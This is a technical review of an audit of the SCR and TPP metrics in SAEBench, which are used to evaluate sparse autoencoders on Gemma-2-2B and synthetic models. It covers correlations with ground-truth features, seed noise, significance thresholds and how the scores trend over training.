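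Sparsity may explain much of the strongly negative correlations between TPP and GT-F1. GT-F1 fell steadily as L0 rose in four of the five types, because latents began to fire when their feature was absent. On Gemma-2-2B, TPP scores rose with L0. If they also did so here, TPP and GT-F1 would move in opposite directions even if TPP measured isolation correctly at any given L0. GT-MCC is the fairer comparison because it held steady or rose slightly with L0. Chanin accepts a test if it tracks either measure, but TPP tracks neither at N = 10.

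These failures can't be due only to a noisy set of SAEs. On the same 35 SAEs, the accuracy of 16-latent sparse probes correlated with GT-MCC at +0.87 when the concept combined two or three in-SAE features, and at +0.49 when it was a single feature.

Unlike SCR and TPP, GT-MCC doesn't measure whether each latent has the right decoder direction. Shuffling an SAE's decoder directions among its latents reduced SCR to zero on Gemma, but it leaves GT-MCC unchanged. A low correlation with GT-MCC could therefore mean that a test measures something GT-MCC doesn't. But none of the 35 SAEs had a shuffled decoder, and it is hard to see why SAEs with more accurate directions would be worse at isolating concepts, as SCR scores at large budgets suggest.

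### Why might a perfect dictionary lose?

On SCR at N = 10, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. It should score highest on a test of how well latents isolate concepts. Chanin doesn't explain the result. There are two plausible explanations, but nobody has tested either.

One is that the budget is too large. In the synthetic tasks, unlike on text, the right number of latents is known. $S$ consists of one or two features, so in the perfect dictionary one or two latents carry it, and the other eight or nine deletions have to fall on something else. Suppose, as an invented example, that a biased probe gets 1.2 units of signal from $S$ and 1 from $T$. A worse SAE splits $S$ evenly over ten latents:

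| Dictionary | Latents deleted | Signal from $S$ left | Signal from $T$ left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect | 10, including the latent for $T$ | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Split | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The perfect dictionary wins easily at N = 1, but at N = 10 it loses if the ten ablated latents include the one for $T$. This would also explain why SCR's correlation falls as N grows, since the SAEs that represent $S$ with the fewest latents use the most ablations on latents that don't represent it.

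This explanation assumes that $T$ is among the ten, which is doubtful. The ranking depends on how much more strongly a latent fires when $S$ is present, and $T$ comes from a different tree, so only the weak random correlations connect them. The parents and children of $S$ are more likely to fill the remaining places, because they can't occur independently of it. Deleting those would mostly remove more of the spurious signal. The explanation is therefore more convincing for N = 500, where almost any latent could be on the list, than for N = 10.

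The other explanation is the misplaced threshold that can also lower SCR scores on text, and it applies even at N = 1. Take the same probe, which adds 1 to its output for $T$ and 1.2 for $S$. It learns only from samples with both features or neither, whose totals are 2.2 and 0, so it will put its threshold about midway, at 1.1. The table shows the output minus the threshold, and a positive number means that the probe predicts $T$:

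| Sample | Before deletion | $S$ fully deleted | $S$ half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ and $S$ | +1.1 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) | +0.5 (right) |
| $T$ only | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) |
| $S$ only | +0.1 (wrong) | −1.1 (right) | −0.5 (right) |
| Neither | −1.1 (right) | −1.1 (right) | −1.1 (right) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Full deletion removes $S$ completely and leaves $T$ intact, but the threshold is still set for outputs that include a contribution from $S$, so the probe predicts that $T$ is absent from every sample. With an oracle accuracy of 100%, full deletion gets an SCR score of 0 and the half-finished deletion gets 0.5. Setting the latent to its average instead would add 0.6 to every output and give an accuracy of 100%.

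Real outputs would be less clear-cut, because feature strengths vary and dozens of other features add noise, but the example shows how an SAE can get a higher SCR score by removing a concept incompletely. The effect is probably smaller for gender. Biographies of men contain "he" and those of women contain "she", so zeroing the latents for both lowers some outputs and raises others, and the shifts largely cancel. In the synthetic data, no feature marks the absence of $S$.

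Two experiments that need little compute would distinguish between the explanations. If the perfect dictionary ranked first at N = 1, the budget would be the likelier cause. If it ranked first only after the probe had learned a new threshold, the cause would be zeroing latents without any retraining.

Training is also unlikely to produce the perfect dictionary, so a developer who compares trained SAEs will probably never have to rank one with a GT-MCC of 1. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a blog post from 2026, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents whose activations were already exactly right. Its GT-MCC was only about 0.87, presumably because of hedging. The perfect dictionary's loss still matters because it shows that a higher SCR score need not mean better isolation.

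### Other synthetic models and other probes

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model. In one, feature strengths vary much more from sample to sample. In the other two, features fire half as often or one and a half times as often. For each variant he trained five new SAEs with different L0 values. All figures are correlations with GT-MCC at N = 10, and "all dictionaries" adds the perfect dictionary and the three degraded controls:

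| Synthetic model | SCR, trained SAEs only | SCR, all dictionaries | TPP on in-SAE features, all dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.65 | +0.64 | +0.18 |
| More variable strengths | +0.90 | +0.64 | +0.75 |
| Features half as frequent | +0.30 | +0.55 | +0.65 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.77 |

The swing from +0.90 to −0.10 is weaker evidence against SCR than Chanin suggests. He considers it too large for sampling noise and counts it among SCR's main failures, but each correlation is based on only five SAEs. With five, a correlation of +0.90 means that the two rankings agree except for one swapped pair of neighbours, and two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about one time in 24. If the true correlation were +0.65 on every variant, panels of five SAEs could easily produce both extremes. Chanin also drew the tasks for each variant only once,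 and he acknowledges in his list of limitations that the swing mixes real differences with noise from that draw.

He is more lenient towards sparse probing, whose correlation was exactly 0 among the trained SAEs on the variant where features are half as frequent. He attributes this to how GT-MCC rises and falls with L0 in that panel, not to a failure of the test. But if a panel of five can mislead about sparse probing, it can also mislead about SCR.

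TPP's correlation on in-SAE features (last column) was between +0.65 and +0.77 on all three variants, far above the +0.18 on the standard model. Some of that is easy to achieve, because four of the nine dictionaries in each variant are either perfect or deliberately broken, compared with four of 39 on the standard model. The figures show that TPP can usually separate very good dictionaries from very bad ones. They are little evidence of whether it can rank the five trained SAEs, and Chanin doesn't give that correlation separately.

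He also varied the batch size for training SCR's probes, which on Gemma had determined how much bias there was to remove. Using all 39 dictionaries of the standard model and one random draw of tasks, he found these correlations with GT-MCC:

| Batch size | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 |
| 16 | +0.79 |
| 32 | +0.70 |
| 64 | +0.54 |

SAEBench's batch size of 16 did best, which is reassuring because Karvonen and colleagues had chosen it for other reasons. But with 9 to 12 pairs of features per draw, SCR's agreement with the right answer depends about as much on which pairs are drawn as on the batch size. Over three draws of tasks at a batch size of 16, the correlation averaged +0.64, so the two draws not shown in the table must have averaged about +0.57. On real text, SAEBench always uses the same eight pairs.

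### From synthetic features to gender and profession

These results all come from one family of synthetic models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so they had to choose these settings without evidence from real models. They also assume that every feature is a single direction, which may not hold for all concepts.

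The way concepts appear in the data matters even more for SCR and TPP. A biography marks gender with several kinds of words, and a good SAE could use ten latents for them. In the synthetic tasks, a concept is only one or two features in a single activation vector, so a budget of ten latents is already more than enough. The best budget is therefore probably larger for text than for synthetic data, and SCR may stay useful on text beyond N = 20.

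Some evidence also suggests that success on the synthetic model doesn't carry over to language models. In the same blog post, Chanin describes letting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, redesign SAEs with little supervision to raise their SynthSAEBench scores. GT-F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, level with ordinary probes, and GT-MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. But one of the main changes, an encoder that refines its first estimate in a further step, seemed to break SAEs on language models at the setting that had worked best. At gentler settings he couldn't tell whether it helped, partly because SCR and TPP often moved in opposite directions. He suspects that Claude fitted the design too closely to one synthetic model.

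## Repeated measurement: noise, training and random seeds

Karvonen and colleagues required every test in SAEBench to be deterministic, so scoring the same SAE twice with the default settings should give the same number. This makes published scores easy to reproduce but hides how much they depend on one random seed. Chanin changed the seed to measure this dependence. He also tracked SCR and TPP scores through long training runs and retrained the same SAE designs from different random starting points.

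### Five scores for one SAE

Chanin ran both tests five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each run used a different seed and recomputed the activations. The SAE stayed the same, so any variation must have come from elsewhere, presumably from which texts the test sampled and how its probes trained. The table shows the mean of the five scores and their standard deviation, or spread:

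| N | SCR mean | SCR spread | TPP mean | TPP spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.016 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.016 | 0.157 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.345 | 0.010 |

SCR is fairly stable, with a spread of about 3% of the mean at N = 20, whereas TPP's spread is 36%. For comparison, the spread of sparse-probing accuracy with five latents was 0.3% of the mean.

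TPP's spread grows up to N = 100 and then shrinks. This may be because a probe's accuracy hardly changes until many of its outputs approach the decision threshold, and then drops quickly. With two deletions almost no probe has reached that point, and with 500 most have. In between, whether a probe has reached it may depend on how that probe's training turned out.

Chanin repeated the exercise on three other SAEs, with these means and spreads:

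| SAE | SCR, N = 20 | TPP, N = 20 | TPP, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.263 ± 0.008 | 0.045 ± 0.016 | 0.094 ± 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.363 ± 0.011 | 0.069 ± 0.021 | 0.138 ± 0.025 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.181 ± 0.004 | 0.039 ± 0.001 | 0.088 ± 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.163 ± 0.005 | 0.026 ± 0.004 | 0.045 ± 0.003 |

At N = 50, TPP's spread on the narrower Gemma SAE was about eight times its spread on the Llama SAE. He writes that the spread differs by up to a factor of about two between SAEs, and that the noise seems largely independent of the model. This is true of his example, SCR at N = 10, but not of TPP. The worst of TPP's noise may therefore be specific to Gemma-2-2B, or even to layer 12. But Karvonen and colleagues used that layer for SAEBench's main comparisons, so the noise affects much of the published evidence.

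The published SAEBench results list a TPP score of 0.025 at N = 10 for the narrower Gemma SAE, while Chanin's five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.037. Both measurements are correct, although the published score is a third lower.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that someone scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the difference is real. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Chanin had only an estimate of $\sigma$, the spread $s$ from five runs, so he used the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. A difference is reliable at the 95% level if it exceeds

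$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

For SCR at N = 20, this threshold is 3.93 × 0.008, or about 0.031, well below the mean of 0.263. For TPP at N = 20, it is 3.93 × 0.016, or about 0.063, which is above the mean of 0.045, so a single run couldn't reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero. The same is true for TPP at N = 10, where the threshold is 0.039 and the mean is 0.025.

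Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE, Chanin's formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

| Runs per SAE | Multiple of $s$ | SCR threshold, N = 20 | TPP threshold, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

These multiples come from the formula. The paper's text gives about 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, the values the formula gives without its factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Anyone who used the printed values would accept differences that are too small.

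The two Gemma SAEs differ in width by a factor of four, and Chanin scored each five times. On SCR at N = 20, their scores differ by 0.100, far above the threshold of about 0.014 implied by their combined spread, so noise doesn't explain why the wider SAE scored lower. On TPP at N = 20, they differ by 0.024, just below the threshold of about 0.027, so even ten runs in total were not enough to distinguish the SAEs. At N = 50, the TPP difference of 0.044 exceeds the threshold of 0.034.

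All of these thresholds assume that the noise in the two SAEs' scores is independent. Researchers usually score both SAEs with the same seed, and so with the same texts and probes. If a seed produces probes that are easy to damage, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes less than it would if the noise were independent. If the two scores have correlation $r$ across seeds, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the threshold.

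Chanin doesn't report this correlation, although he used the same five seeds for every SAE and could calculate it. It may well be high for TPP on Gemma, because both SAEs on that layer had large spreads while the SAEs on other models had small ones, which suggests that the noise comes from the probes. However, if the probes from a shared seed happen to suit one of the SAEs, every rerun with that seed will repeat the error.

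### Scores that fall as training continues

For the next experiment, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One of each type had $k$ = 50 and the other $k$ = 100, where $k$ is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as the SAEs in the SAEBench suite. He ran the tests on 28 checkpoints of each and fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens. These are slopes, in score per billion tokens:

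| Test and SAE | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK, $k$ = 50 | +0.039 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, $k$ = 100 | +0.016 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, $k$ = 50 | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, $k$ = 100 | +0.019 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, $k$ = 50 | −0.040 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
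| SCR, BatchTopK, $k$ = 100 | −0.019 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.060 |
| SCR, Matryoshka, $k$ = 50 | −0.009 | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

During training, TPP rose on all four SAEs at budgets up to N = 10 and fell on all four at budgets of N = 50 or more. SCR fell at every budget on both BatchTopK SAEs. On both Matryoshka SAEs, it fell at budgets of N = 50 or more but not at N = 10. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved throughout training.

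The SCR declines are too large to be noise. A slope of −0.065 lowers the score by about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, which is three times the threshold for comparing two single runs at N = 10. Each slope uses about 24 checkpoints. If their scores are as noisy as Chanin's repeated runs, a slope's standard error is about half the spread of those runs, or 0.004 for SCR at N = 10. The TPP trends are less certain. At N = 50, the declines of the two Matryoshka SAEs are only about twice their standard error, though those at N = 500 are clearer. Chanin trained each of these SAEs once, so the slopes could differ with another training seed.

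Two of his claims go beyond the data. He says the falling scores at N = 500 imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but he excluded untrained SAEs from this analysis. He also says TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains and lists this among its failures at standard settings, but at N = 10, which he treats as standard, TPP improved on every SAE.

Chanin reasons that a score that falls during training must reflect something other than quality. This assumes that more training improves isolation, which may be wrong. The sparsity rule rewards absorption, and an SAE may absorb more concepts as it learns more specific latents. That would fit the SCR results at N = 10 and N = 20, where scores fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAE with $k$ = 50, whose design resists absorption. If so, SCR correctly detected that the BatchTopK SAEs were getting worse at isolating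 concepts.

The declines at large budgets may have another cause. If training concentrates a concept in fewer latents, a small budget removes more of the concept, while a large budget deletes more latents for other things. This would account for TPP's change from rising to falling as N grows, but not for SCR's fall on BatchTopK SAEs at N = 2. Running SAEBench's absorption test on the same checkpoints would show whether absorption increased. Chanin left that test out of his audit because it diagnoses one fault rather than measuring overall quality.

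Whatever the cause, SCR comparisons are fair only between SAEs with the same amount of training. Given the slopes above, another billion tokens would lower a BatchTopK SAE's SCR score at N = 20 by almost 0.07. A new design could therefore beat an older one only because its developers trained it on fewer tokens.

### Why the 2024 scores rose

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that both scores rise on average during training, and they recommended monitoring this as a sanity check. They tested checkpoints after 0, 2, 20, 62 and 200 million tokens, and on average SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million. Chanin's findings mostly concern a later stage of training. His slopes start at 100 million tokens, so only the last of the 2024 checkpoints falls within the period he analysed.

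Both results can therefore be right. Scores rise steeply while an SAE learns its first useful latents, then change slowly, falling for some designs and budgets. Most scores on the SAEBench checkpoints changed little after 50 million tokens, which is broadly consistent with this pattern, but Karvonen and colleagues do not mention SCR or TPP specifically when describing that result.

The timing may not explain everything. The 2024 experiments used TopK and Standard SAEs on layer 19, and the SAEBench checkpoints came from TopK and ReLU SAEs. Chanin tested none of these types. He also reports that SCR and TPP were already declining at large budgets in a separate set of Matryoshka SAEs trained for only 300 million tokens. The decline may therefore begin early for some designs, at a point where the 2024 study had only one or two checkpoints.

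### Retraining the same design

Chanin's third experiment, which used those shorter training runs, is closest to how developers use the tests. Developers more often want to know whether a small change to a design helped, and rarely need a benchmark to tell a Matryoshka SAE from a ReLU one. Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants that differ only in how many inner widths they sample at each training step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds, for a total of 12 SAEs, and checked which variant came first on each test.

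At N = 10, SCR picked a different winner for each seed, and so did TPP. Reconstruction error picked the same variant all three times. As Chanin points out, the disagreement is weak evidence by itself, because three random picks from four variants would all differ in

$$\frac{4}{4}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{2}{4} = 37.5\%$$

of cases. At N = 20, SCR picked two different winners and TPP three.

He also divided the variation in each score into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training seeds within a variant, and differences between checkpoints of the same run. The table includes sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five:

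| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, N = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

In Chanin's simulations of pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 10% in about one trial in 50 and 20% in fewer than one in 1,000. By this standard, SCR at N = 20 shows weak evidence of a difference between the variants, and TPP at N = 20 shows none. With only three seeds, the percentages are rough.

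The four variants may isolate concepts equally well, even though they differ slightly in reconstruction. If they do, there is no best variant for SCR and TPP to identify. This experiment therefore can't show whether the two tests missed a real improvement.

The two scores vary for different reasons. On SCR at N = 20, checkpoints from the same run had similar scores, while runs with different seeds did not. Part of the difference between seeds is probably real. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. SCR may be measuring, fairly consistently, a property that changes from one training run to the next. A developer would still have to train each design several times before attributing a better score to the design. TPP varied mostly between checkpoints of a single run, and it is harder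 to see how an SAE's ability to isolate concepts could rise and fall that quickly.

### The advice to avoid both tests

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. He bases this on the results above and on the two metrics' weak or negative correlations with known features in synthetic data. He co-authored SAEBench and implemented part of its absorption test. He recommends replacing SCR and TPP with reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, descriptions of latents and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

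Some of his strongest evidence comes from budgets that the SAEBench paper had already warned about. That paper's main setting was N = 20, and the usual differences between designs held up to N = 50 but not at N = 500, so failures at larger budgets are unsurprising. But the tests also failed in some cases at smaller budgets. At N = 20, SCR fell during training on both BatchTopK SAEs, and TPP's threshold on the wider Gemma SAE was larger than its score. At N = 50, within the range that Karvonen and colleagues considered consistent, both scores fell on all four SAEs.

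Another objection is that the differences between SAE types are often much larger than the noise. In Sarawatula and Klindt's whitening experiments, the gap between ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs was more than four times the single-run threshold on SCR and about twice the threshold on TPP. Noise can't account for gaps this large, but they could still reflect something other than isolation, such as how many latents each design uses for a concept.

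Chanin's own measurements also count in SCR's favour. For the four SAEs in the long training runs, he divided the variation between SAEs by the jitter between checkpoints of the same SAE. Higher ratios mean that a test separates the SAEs more clearly:

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4–6.6 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0–3.9 |
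| RAVEL disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Descriptions of latents | 1.8 |
| SCR, N = 50 to 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1–1.6 |

At small budgets, SCR distinguished between these SAEs better than RAVEL or the test of latent descriptions did, though Chanin recommends both. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also found that choices in the scoring procedure for descriptions caused more variation than the SAE's design did. Any objection to SCR at small budgets therefore has to be about what it measures, not how noisy it is. For TPP at N = 10, noise alone is a good reason for caution.

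The recommended alternatives also don't test whether deleting a small, fixed number of latents removes a concept. Chanin calls sae-probes the most reliable test he examined, but it only reads latents and doesn't delete them. An intact SAE and one with shuffled decoder directions both scored 0.881 on it. RAVEL intervenes on latents, and its disentanglement score varied by only 0.2% between runs on the wider Gemma SAE. But SAEBench's version has data only for Gemma-2-2B, takes about 45 minutes per SAE, and doesn't limit how many latents an edit can use.

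These objections strengthen the case for SCR considerably more than the case for TPP. A large SCR difference at N = 10 or 20 is worth taking seriously if the SAEs had equal training and the difference appears across several seeds. Distinguishing a TPP difference of 0.02 on Gemma-2-2B from noise takes about seven runs per SAE, unless shared seeds cancel much of the noise. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) had advised, even before the audit, using both tests only as additional evidence within a broader evaluation.

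The other SAEBench developers don't appear to have replied publicly to Chanin's advice. The page for version 0.6.0 of their software package, *SAE Bench*, lists SCR and TPP without a warning, alongside the newer sae-probes. The developers tell users there to compare SAEs at several sparsities so that they don't mistake noise for progress, but don't suggest repeating a test with different seeds. The abstract of Chanin's paper on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still says nobody should use the two tests to evaluate SAEs.
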